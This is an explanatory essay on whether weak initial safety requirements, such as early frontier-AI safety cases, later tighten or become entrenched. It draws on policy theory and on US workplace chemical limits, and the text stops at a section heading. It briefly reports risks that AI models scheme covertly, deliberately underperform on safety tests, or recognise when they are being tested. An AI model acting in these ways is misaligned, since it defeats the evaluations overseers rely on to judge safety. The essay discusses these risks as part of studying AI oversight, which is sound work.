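# Whether weak initial safety requirements later tighten or become entrenched

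## What a weak first requirement is, and the argument for starting with one

In safety regulation, a first requirement is the earliest binding or publicly promised standard in a field, such as the first exposure limit for a workplace chemical or the first test that a medical device had to pass before sale. Regulators sometimes raise such a standard as they learn more, but sometimes leave it unchanged for decades after the evidence has turned against it. Which of these happens matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Some researchers want the companies that build these systems to submit safety cases now, when nobody knows how to write a fully convincing one, and expect the requirement to get stricter later.

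### Safety cases and goal-based rules

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer normally writes it, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides whether to let the system go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides the document into four parts: an objective that defines "safe enough", arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that limits where the case applies. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade the reader otherwise.

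Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for an imaginary AI model. The objective is that the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried (an "inability argument"), because it falls short of a set of dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes test results, expert opinion on which capabilities matter, and a report from outsiders who attacked the model. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, after which the developer must write a new case. Capability tests are far from enough to establish a figure like one in ten million, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems.

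Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in detailed design rules.

Bishop, Penny and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, used the example of a cliff to explain the change from prescriptive to goal-based rules. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to put a one-metre rail along the edge. A goal-based rule requires the owner to keep people from falling off, but lets the owner choose the method and use a safety case to persuade the regulator that it works. Bishop and colleagues, who were drafting rules for British air traffic control software, objected to prescriptive rules for several reasons. An owner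 who installs the rail has done everything the law requires, so if someone still falls, whoever wrote the rule is blamed. The rule is also based on past experience, which may be a poor guide to new hazards. And because it reflects the best practice of the year it was written, it dates quickly and may eventually prevent the owner from installing something better.

A goal-based rule should in principle remain adequate for longer, because its text can stay the same for thirty years while the regulator asks for more and more proof. The draft air traffic rules set out five "assurance evidence levels" for this, each with a more rigorous argument and more evidence than the one below. But a regulator can also ask for less without changing the text, and outsiders may never notice, because safety cases are often confidential.

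There is little evidence that goal-based regulation works better than rules-based regulation. Decker (2018), in *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, found few systematic studies of the two approaches and few pure examples of either, since most real regimes mix them. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether there was any empirical basis for preferring one to the other and reached no definite answer. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly think they do.

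### The argument for requiring immature safety cases

The current literature on safety cases for frontier AI dates from 2024, when Clymer and colleagues published one early proposal and Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, took up the subject the same year. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and other AISI staff, states that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". They do not know how to word the central claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far test results carry over to new situations. Future models might also deliberately underperform on the tests. AISI still calls it "crucial to start now".

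Turned into an argument for a requirement, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for an advanced AI system, and waiting until somebody can would take too long.
2. Writing incomplete cases shows developers what evidence they are missing.
3. Reviewing incomplete cases teaches reviewers how to judge them.
4. As the evidence and the reviewers improve, whoever sets the requirement raises it.

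Buhl and colleagues argue in a 2024 proposal that developers should start writing safety cases now, because the methods will develop through practice. They are more cautious about regulation. They say decision-makers should not rely on safety cases until the methods are sturdier, and regulators may want to wait until they can tell developers clearly what they expect. In the meantime, a government could require developers to submit safety cases without taking any power to penalise them, and a provisional review body could start by giving advice and take decisions later. The weakest requirement they describe is therefore a duty to write a safety case and submit it to reviewers who can comment on it but not reject it.

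*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) makes a similar argument against waiting to set guidelines for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Its reasoning is that early guidelines will be flawed, but the flaws will show where people disagree, and a field without guidelines may grow too large and varied to organise later. This seems reasonable, but the argument is for a draft that a research community keeps revising, which is much easier to change than a legal duty.

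The best test so far of whether writing a safety case exposes missing evidence is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), in which six outside reviewers examined a case published by Google DeepMind. In the case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" meant the neural network alone or included the tools and safeguards around it.

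They also disputed a central premise, that a model would need the stealth of a top human to do severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth. DeepMind supported a related premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, with little more than a short paragraph of analogy.

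This is decent support for the claim that written cases expose gaps, since nobody outside DeepMind could have found these holes in an unpublished argument. But DeepMind's own authors had left the gaps in and outsiders found them, which suggests that the benefit depends on hostile readers at least as much as on writing. The reviewers did praise the case as unusually explicit, and they could not establish whether it had informed a real deployment decision or was only a research exercise. Feakins and colleagues report a harsher view from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

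A good safety case used to prove that its writers understood their system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that it is becoming weaker evidence of this as developers hurry and AI tools generate more of the documents. A company that has a model draft its safety case may learn very little from it. Barrett and colleagues propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain and challenge the case, and predict what the system will do. They have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

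The DeepMind review also provides some support for the claim that reviewing builds skill. The team spent about four person-months on one argument about one kind of risk from one model, and produced a list of recommendations for future reviewers. They learned that a formal method for weighing the evidence can be skipped when time is short, because it made them look more closely but its outputs were of no direct use. But independent researchers gained that skill, and a regulator can gain it only by doing such reviews or hiring people who have.

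Experience in older industries suggests that learning is slow. Bishop and colleagues found that some British defence contractors still struggled to make reasonable arguments after several years under goal-based standards. Safety specialists were scarce, and firms asked them to justify systems that other engineers had already designed. Often nobody had collected the necessary data. Bishop and colleagues thought full adoption might take several years. AI developers will release many new models over a similar period.

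### The last step is a historical prediction

The first three of the four steps are about knowledge, and the last is about what institutions do with it. Buhl and colleagues say that regulators should expect their standards to need updating. That is surely right, but many standards that needed updating have not been updated. Work on AI evaluations cannot settle whether this one would be updated. The only direct evidence is what happened to first requirements elsewhere.

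Buhl and colleagues list "rule lock-in", the difficulty of changing a rule once it exists, among the reasons to prefer safety cases to specific rules. They reason that a goal like "no unacceptable risk" never needs rewriting. That reduces lock-in of the written rule, but not obviously of the standard that reviewers apply in practice. If a regulator accepts a thin safety case from one company this year, the next company will point to it, and the regulator can then refuse an equally thin case only by admitting a mistake or treating competitors differently. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that regulators could gradually turn the best practices found in safety cases into precise rules for less advanced systems, which would bring back ordinary lock-in. Feakins and colleagues object to a similar idea from Clymer and colleagues because a safety case is supposed to change throughout a system's life,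 and hard standards do not.

*Governing the Rule Space* (2026) raises the same worry about quantum technology, warning that early standards may fix premature choices in place. For a standard that regulators intend as a stopgap, it recommends a review clause, which requires someone to reconsider the standard at a set time or after a set event, and a sunset clause, under which the standard lapses unless someone renews it. Finding out whether such clauses work as intended again requires looking at past cases.

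How much it matters whether a weak requirement later tightens depends on what would happen without it. Someone who thinks the alternative is no requirement can support a weak one even if it never improves, provided it does not give false reassurance. The question matters more to someone who expects a strong requirement to become politically possible within a few years, because a government with a weak one in force can say it has already dealt with the matter.

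### Four outcomes

After a first requirement takes effect, it can tighten, loosen or become entrenched. It tightens when a change demands more safety, more evidence or wider coverage than before. It loosens when a change demands less, whether in the text or only in enforcement. It is entrenched when it stays in force after those responsible have good evidence that it is too weak, because changing it would take a lot of money or effort or because someone is blocking the change.

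The remaining outcome is tightening only on paper, where the written requirement becomes stricter but firms remove no more risk than they did before. For example, a regulator might double the required length of a safety case, and developers might fill the extra pages without changing any model. Safety engineers call such documents "paper safety".

A requirement can also get stricter in one respect and stay weak in another. At least five matter for safety cases.

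| What can change | A weak version | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Level | The developer must avoid "severe harm", undefined | A numerical limit on the risk of a stated harm |
| Coverage | One kind of risk, at public release | All serious risks, from training onwards |
| Evidence demanded | The developer's own capability tests | Tests that outsiders can repeat, and proof that safeguards hold |
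| Independence of review | The developer's own staff | An outside body with access to the model |
| Power to block | Reviewers comment | Reviewers can stop training or release |

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets out requirements that are strong in some respects and weak in others. The company says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Under its guidelines, as Bu Shuqing reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must write a dissenting report on each safety case, and every senior reviewer holds a veto. These reviewers have a lot of power to block but much less independence, because they are OpenAI's own executives.

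### Reading the historical record

The first difficulty with historical cases is that the well-known ones are not a representative sample. Lord Cullen's 1990 inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster pushed British regulators towards the goal-based approach, so anyone who studies Piper Alpha will see a disaster followed by reform. Near misses that changed nothing seldom get a public inquiry, so they are seldom studied. Scandals about outdated rules create the opposite bias, because a rule that regulators updated on schedule makes no news. Well-documented cases therefore cannot show what percentage of first requirements improve. They are more useful for finding mechanisms, especially where the same condition was present in one field that tightened its requirements and another that did not. If both fields had review clauses, for example, then a review clause is not enough to make requirements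 tighten.

The effects of new technology can also be mistaken for the effects of a rule. Suppose a government limits emissions from a type of factory, a cheap filter comes on the market, emissions drop, and the government then lowers the limit to what most factories already achieve. This looks like a success for gradual tightening, but the filter may have caused nearly all of the drop. It would be evidence for the rule if firms it didn't cover cut their emissions more slowly, or if the filter was developed because of the rule. Safety cases for AI could mislead in the same way. If monitoring models becomes cheap, the cases will look better each year whether or not any regulator asked for more.

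A rule that has never changed counts as entrenched only if there is evidence that it was too weak, and a date by which the people in charge had that evidence. If the one-metre rail has stood for fifty years and nobody has gone over it, the regulator was right to leave it alone. But a weak requirement can keep evidence of its weakness from ever appearing. If the regulator never asks cliff owners to report falls, it will have no record of them, and the rail will still look adequate.

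## Why first rules persist, tighten or loosen

In 1978 the British government introduced the Barnett formula as a temporary way to adjust public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It was still in use when *Dynamics of Policymaking* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2016) cited it as an example of a policy that stays in place until policymakers agree on a replacement. This is usually called "lock-in", but people use the term for several different things. Changing a rule may have become difficult, or somebody may be able to block a change that would otherwise be easy. A rule may also keep its exact wording but protect people less and less, because circumstances have changed or because firms no longer follow it closely.

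### Switching costs that rise over time

The idea that switching gets more expensive comes from the economics of technology. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. A few chance adoptions put one technology ahead, the lead makes it more attractive, and the economy can end up stuck with it even if a rival would have been better. Ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to make it switch.

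*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applied the idea of increasing returns to political institutions. "Path dependence" often means little more than "history matters", so Pierson narrowed it to processes in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely. His illustration is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the second draw is two in three. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, another draw changes the mix by less than one percentage point. The mix eventually stabilises, but nobody can predict at the start what it will be.

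Pierson takes from Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern: high set-up costs, learning by doing, benefits from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. A safety-case requirement would probably meet all four. Developers would hire teams and build their testing around the first template. Reviewers would get good at judging that type of argument, and auditors would learn the same format. Everyone would invest further in the template because they expected it to last.

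However, these costs entrench the type of rule more than its level. Suppose every owner in the earlier cliff example has bought machinery to make one-metre rails. Raising the requirement to 1.1 metres is then fairly cheap, but switching from rails to nets means scrapping the machinery. Increasing returns can therefore make tightening easier, as long as the regulator wants a stricter version of the same rule. For AI, this suggests that the kind of evidence first required matters more than the amount. A regulator that starts with capability tests can easily add more. It will find it harder to switch to another kind of evidence, which it may need to do if models learn to recognise when they are being tested.

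The economists Liebowitz and Margolis think harmful lock-in is rare. As Pierson reports it, they argue that investors who spot a better technology can make money by backing it, so markets tend to escape bad paths, and that it is odd to call a result inefficient if people made the best choice they could with the information they had. Other critics deny that superior technologies lost out in famous cases like the QWERTY keyboard. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better political institution or raise venture capital to build one, that politicians have short time horizons, and that the people who design political institutions generally make them hard to change. This is a convincing reason to expect more lock-in in regulation than in markets, but it does not show how much there is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) extends the idea to early decisions about AI governance,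 with railway gauges as the main historical support.

### Veto points and drift

A veto point is a stage at which somebody can stop a change, such as a committee vote or a second legislative chamber. It can preserve a rule, whether weak or strict, even when most people want to change it and the change would cost little. Farrell (2005) argues in *Layering and Drift* that the US political system has so many veto points that large changes, like abolishing a whole programme, are extremely difficult.

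A rule can achieve less over time even if its text stays the same. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, used the term "drift" for changes in a policy's effects that happen without significant changes in the policy itself. In the early 1990s, private health coverage in the United States was shrinking. Reformers tried to extend public coverage to make up for it, but conservatives and affected industries defeated them. The law did not change, but more people faced medical costs on their own. Hacker argues that when circumstances are already weakening a popular programme, its opponents only need to block updates, which is easier than repeal and attracts less attention.

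*The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) gives examples of drift that are close to safety regulation, where a rule weakens because it stays the same while circumstances change. Inflation erodes a minimum wage that isn't linked to prices, and an inspectorate gets weaker if the industry grows and the number of inspectors does not. The paper distinguishes drift from conversion, in which officials reinterpret an old rule to serve a new purpose, and from layering, in which legislators add a new policy on top of an old one. Drift is more likely where politics is polarised, there are many veto points, and the rule has no automatic update such as inflation indexing.

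Requirements for frontier AI seem unusually prone to drift. Suppose a rule makes developers test for ten dangerous capabilities, and two years later their models have an eleventh. Every developer still complies and the rule hasn't changed, but it covers less of the danger. The regulator would have to keep tightening the rule to maintain the same level of protection. A regulator that left it alone would be deciding to accept more risk without appearing to.

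Drift creates pressure for reform because the people it harms organise. But the old rule is still in place, so they often settle for workarounds, which cause new problems. Galvin and Hacker followed American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. Congress eventually passed major revisions in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. Galvin and Hacker chose the cases to get this variation, so the even split doesn't estimate how likely major revision is. They also chose cases they could follow over long periods because drift usually takes a long time to play out, and AI developers may not leave a regulator that much time.

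### Departures that become the standard

A rule can also weaken because people stop following it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how a practice that violates a safety norm gradually comes to count as normal because no disaster follows.

Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had openly documented erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, on earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and people at NASA took this as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning because of the cold. Originally somebody had to show that a flight was safe, but by then the engineers had to show that it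 was unsafe. NASA launched, and *Challenger* broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

The 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's final launch, all completed without losing a crew, were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still have about an 8 percent chance of completing 24 in a row.

Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms behind such cases, none of which requires bad faith: schedules put pressure on safety work, people treat past success as proof of safety, divisions within an organisation keep warnings from those who could act on them, and overseers grow close to the firms they oversee. Barkett and colleagues argue that all four are present in frontier AI companies, which mostly define and run their own safety evaluations. That seems plausible, but the historical support is three famous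 disasters (*Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX), which, as they acknowledge, cannot show how often the process ends in failure.

The weakest kind of safety-case requirement, where reviewers can comment but not reject, seems especially likely to lose force over time. If reviewers point out a gap five times, and each time the company releases the model anyway and nothing goes wrong, the sixth objection will be hard to take seriously, even if the gap was real every time.

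### Bargaining from a weak rule

All of these mechanisms can keep a weak rule weak, but a separate question is whether a weak rule makes a strong one harder to get than no rule would. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) presents the standard model for questions like this, although its subject is school budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters either accept it or get a fallback amount set by law. The official wants as much money as possible. If the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it lets the official get a larger budget, because voters will accept a budget that is too big to avoid one that is far too small.

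The same logic applies to safety rules. Suppose that, on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, a proposer wants a rule at 8 and a veto player, whose consent the proposer needs, wants 5. Each prefers whichever rule is closer to their own ideal, and the veto player accepts a proposal if it is as close to 5 as the existing rule.

If the existing rule is at 1, it is four points from the veto player's ideal of 5. She will accept anything up to 9, which is four points away on the other side, so the proposer asks for 8 and gets it. If the existing rule is at 4, it is only one point from her ideal. She will accept nothing above 6, so the proposer gets 6.

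Now suppose that living with the first rule moves the veto player's ideal from 5 to 7. The rule at 4 is now three points too weak for her, so she would accept anything up to 10, and the proposer gets 8 again.

| Existing rule | Outcome if the veto player wants 5 | Outcome if the veto player wants 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 (no change) | 8 |
| 6 | 6 (no change) | 8 |

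A weak rule blocks a stronger one when it mostly satisfies the veto player and doesn't change her views. It helps a stronger rule pass when experience with it changes her views enough to offset that satisfaction. If the rule starts at 4, moving the veto player's ideal from 5 to 6 is enough for the proposer to get 8.

The model implies, a little oddly, that very weak rules do no harm. A rule at 1 or 2 satisfies nobody, so it leaves the proposer as strong as before, while a moderately strict rule is an obstacle to tightening. But this assumes that the veto player knows how strict the existing rule is. If she thinks a rule at 1 is at 4, she will refuse anything above 6, and in the meantime people get only the protection of a rule at 1. A long safety case with little evidence behind it could easily cause this mistake.

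The best test of the model comes from Oregon school districts, which Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal studied before and after a change in the fallback in *The twilight of the setter?*. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposed levy often fell back on zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms, which sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is good support for the mechanism in the setting the model was built for. AI legislation is messier than the model, in which Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote, a proposer who knows everyone's preferences, and no trading of votes between issues.

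Buisseret and Bernhardt model two rounds of policymaking instead of a single vote. The rule from the first round is the fallback in the second, and an election in between may replace the proposer, the veto player or both. A reformer who expects to be in power later with a sympathetic veto player has a reason to wait, because a partial reform now would reduce the discontent that could support a larger one later. A reformer who expects gridlock should accept whatever reform is available now. For the same reason, opponents can pass a partial reform themselves to prevent a bigger one. On one reading, the 1867 Reform Act, in which a Conservative government extended the vote to working-class men, delayed further reform for nearly 20 years.

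In 2009 an American environmental coalition called TheClean.org opposed a bill to create a carbon trading system, partly because the public might take the bill as a sign that the problem was solved. The bill never became law, so this concern was never tested.

Whether a proposer should accept a weak rule now or wait for a stricter one depends partly on how long the next rule would last. Suppose the current rule has a strictness of 1 and today's veto player wants only 2.5, so the proposer can get no more than 4. After two years, someone who wants 5 may replace this veto player. Accepting 4 now makes the rule three points stricter for those two years. But if the replacement comes, the proposer will then get 6 instead of 8, so the next rule will be two points weaker for as long as it lasts. If the chance of a replacement is 50 percent, waiting is better only if the next rule would last more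 than six years. This favours accepting the weak rule in a field where laws quickly go out of date. However, the calculation counts every year equally, and someone who expects most of the danger from AI to come after the next few years should give more weight to the later rule.

### Evidence that weak rules lead to stronger ones

People who favour starting with weak rules are in effect betting that the veto player's views will change, or that the weak rule will create something a strong rule needs. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) describes how this might happen. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until somebody can prove it safe, and so judges weaker rules largely by whether they help bring about that ban.

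Some benefits of a weak rule are practical. To restrict advanced AI, a government has to know who can build it, and a weak rule can set up that monitoring. A standards body would partly settle who oversees the companies. Mandatory publication of safety tests and protection for whistleblowers make alarming behaviour more likely to come to light, which could change the minds of people who were content with the weak rule. Politicians might also get used to regulating AI and become more willing to go further. This last benefit is the most speculative because it depends on attitudes changing, while the monitoring and the standards body would be useful to a later regulator either way.

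Dickens also sees ways for a weak first rule to backfire. Politicians may feel they have already dealt with the problem. If the law makes companies publish safety frameworks and then follow them, companies may publish frameworks that demand little of them. Campaigning for a weak rule also takes time away from campaigning for a strong one, although publicly supporting California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act had little downside because neither bill was competing with a stronger one.

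Dickens briefly reviewed the literature and found the evidence inconclusive. Strong rules have followed weak ones in some cases but not others, and where they did, a change in public attitudes could have caused both. Dickens supports weak rules on balance but would rather put extra effort into strong ones.

The most rigorous study Dickens found was a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues of experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. Dickens reports that the results were mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect.

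The mixed results on the foot-in-the-door effect are only weak evidence against starting small with AI regulation. The experiments test whether an individual who has said yes once will say yes again. When a second AI bill comes up, many of the legislators may be new, the companies will have had time to organise, and members will be thinking about their party and their voters. Even a large and reliable effect in individuals would have been little help in predicting what a legislature will do.

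### Weak rules that cover only some firms

The bargaining example assumed that a weak rule provides at least some extra safety while it lasts. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a situation in which a weak rule results in less safety than having no rule.

Their game has two firms. A creator builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. It goes in this order:

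1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The creator builds the model and pays for some level of safety.
4. The specialist adds more safety if it wants to, or if the rule makes it.
5. The product earns revenue, which rises with its final level of safety.

Either firm can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

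In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue equals its final level. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so every extra unit costs more than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each adds 0.25, and the product's final safety level is 0.5. The creator receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the creator. Because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway, the creator can add nothing and still collect half the revenue, or 0.245, at no cost, which is more than 0.1875. The specialist then has to provide all the safety itself, which uses up nearly all its profit but still leaves it slightly better off than walking away. The product ends up at 0.49, less safe than it was without the rule.

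A lower minimum can cause a larger fall than the one from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum on the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 brings the product down to exactly that minimum, so a badly chosen rule could remove almost a quarter of the safety.

| Minimum for creator | Minimum for specialist | Creator adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
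|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The last row gives an example in which the regulator covers the creator too. With minimums of 0.5 for the creator and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both firms earn more than they did with no rule. They could not have reached this outcome by agreement alone, because once the creator had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25, and the creator would have foreseen that. The rule acts as a commitment device by making each firm's promise believable to the other.

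Laufer and colleagues prove that however the two firms split the revenue, as long as both get a share, some weak minimum on the specialist alone will backfire. They found the same effect in simulations where firms also choose how much to spend on performance. A minimum backfires only if it is below the level of safety that firms would have reached anyway, and a strict enough minimum on the specialist alone raises safety. The result also depends on customers paying for safety. If they pay nothing for it, firms in the simple version of the model provide none without a rule, so a rule can't reduce it.

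The assumption that customers pay something for safety is reasonable for medical software, but much less so for catastrophic risks, where most of the potential victims are not customers. The backfiring result is an argument against a compromise that might be easier to pass, in which hospitals and banks have to show that their AI products are safe but the company that trained the underlying model has no such duty. It doesn't apply to the proposals for frontier safety cases, because they put the duty on the companies that create the models.

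## US workplace chemical limits that stayed at their first values

In May 1971 the US government set legal limits for about 400 chemicals in workplace air. Nearly all of these limits are unchanged, although the agency that enforces them has admitted since at least 1993 that many are too weak.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) calls its workplace chemical limits permissible exposure limits. Most cap the average concentration a worker breathes over an eight-hour shift. Someone who spends two hours at 150 parts per million (ppm), two at 75 and four at 50 has an average exposure of 81.25 ppm, which is legal if the limit is 100 ppm. Some chemicals also have a cap on short peaks.

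### Quick to adopt, slow to change

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allowed OSHA, for two years, to turn existing federal and consensus standards into law without a hearing or public comment. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), about 400 limits came from rules for federal contractors, which had taken them from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of workplace health specialists. The limits mostly dealt with immediate effects, not diseases that develop after years of low exposure.

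Congress meant this as a start. A Senate report called it essential that the standards be "constantly improved and replaced as new knowledge and techniques are developed". But after the two years were up, OSHA had to use the Act's ordinary procedure for nearly every change. As the courts interpret it, OSHA must:

1. publish a proposal, take comments, and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one;
2. show that workers face a significant risk at the existing limit;
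3. show that the new limit would substantially reduce that risk;
4. show that typical firms in the affected industries have, or could develop, the technology to meet it;
5. show that the cost would not threaten those industries' existence or competitive structure;
6. support all of this with substantial evidence.

OSHA did not have to do any of this for the 1968 numbers, or show that they were safe. It can lower them only after showing that they are unsafe.

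The second step comes from a 1980 Supreme Court decision known as the Benzene case. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. It reasoned that benzene causes leukaemia, that the evidence did not show any safe level, and that 1 ppm was the lowest level employers could feasibly reach. The Court threw out the new limit because OSHA had not first found a significant risk at 10 ppm.

The Court gave two examples to explain what "significant" meant. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour that was 2 percent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and the Court said it was not imposing a "mathematical straitjacket". OSHA nevertheless adopted the higher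 risk as its working rule, and treats one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career as clearly significant.

The Benzene decision helped turn each revision into a research project, in which OSHA selects the best exposure data, fits a statistical model, and extrapolates to doses lower than those in the studies. The decision did not require scientific certainty, however, and OSHA later issued a new benzene standard.

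### The attempt to update everything at once

By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances under the ordinary procedure. At that pace, it would have needed about 300 years to deal with the 428 chemicals it now wanted to cover. ACGIH had kept revising its list of "threshold limit values", or TLVs. Robinson, Paxman and Rappaport (1991), in *Implications of OSHA’s Reliance on TLVs in Developing the Air Contaminants Standard*, counted 234 substances for which the 1987 list was stricter than OSHA's limits, and another 168 that OSHA did not regulate at all. So OSHA decided to do roughly what it had done in 1971 and base a single large rule on the new list.

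OSHA issued the rule in January 1989, lowering 212 limits and adding 164. It discussed more than 2,000 studies. To find out whether employers could comply, it also ran the largest survey in its history and received responses from 5,700 firms. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 683 deaths a year.

OSHA had so many chemicals to get through that it estimated the size of the risk only for the carcinogens. For the rest, it checked whether studies had found harm below the existing limit. If they had, it chose a lower limit by judgement, sometimes with a safety margin.

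OSHA's rule was not especially strict. NIOSH, the federal research institute that recommends standards to OSHA, had six weeks to comment on the draft list and disputed 98 of the limits as too weak. Where NIOSH had its own recommended limit, OSHA's was always higher, typically by a factor of 2.5. Robinson and colleagues also cite Castleman and Ziem's earlier finding that 104 of ACGIH's values rested on unpublished claims, often from scientists whose employers had a financial interest in the chemical.

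Industry groups sued because OSHA had grouped too many chemicals together with too little evidence. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, sued because the limits were too weak and included no duty to monitor exposure. Together they challenged 23 of the 428 limits. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down all 428.

In *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (published by Justia), the judges accepted that OSHA could put many chemicals in one rule, but required it to justify each limit separately. They found that OSHA had not given enough support for any of the limits. For most of the chemicals, OSHA had summarised a few studies and declared the risk significant without estimating it. The limit for bismuth telluride seemed to rest on a single study, which found almost no effects in animals at several times the permitted concentration.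 For aluminium welding fume, OSHA had cited no studies at all.

The judges also objected that some limits were too weak. OSHA estimated that its new limit for vinyl bromide would still leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, and the only reason it gave for not setting a lower limit was a lack of time and resources.

OSHA's cost analysis was also poor. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, OSHA had compared dry cleaners' costs with the profits of the whole personal services sector, including barbers, funeral homes and photography studios, which made the burden look much smaller than it was. It had not analysed industrial degreasing operations, the other main users.

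These defects were real, but it is harder to see why they should have brought down the 405 limits that nobody had challenged individually. The judges said the examples reflected a fault in OSHA's whole method. They conceded that this method might be the only practical way to make a "much needed revision", but said OSHA would have to get Congress to change the law first. The AFL-CIO had sued for stricter limits and ended up with the ones from 1971. Margaret Seminario of the federation told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but that the unchallenged limits should have stayed in effect.

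The judges had complained that the 1989 limit for carbon tetrachloride, about 2 ppm, would still leave 3.7 extra deaths per 1,000 workers. But by striking it down, they brought back the older, looser limit of 10 ppm.

OSHA stopped enforcing the new limits in March 1993. In *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice withdrawing them, OSHA wrote that many of the old limits were out of date and did not protect workers well enough. This is a clear case of entrenchment, because the old limits stayed even though the agency had published the evidence against them.

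### The abandoned effort on seven chemicals

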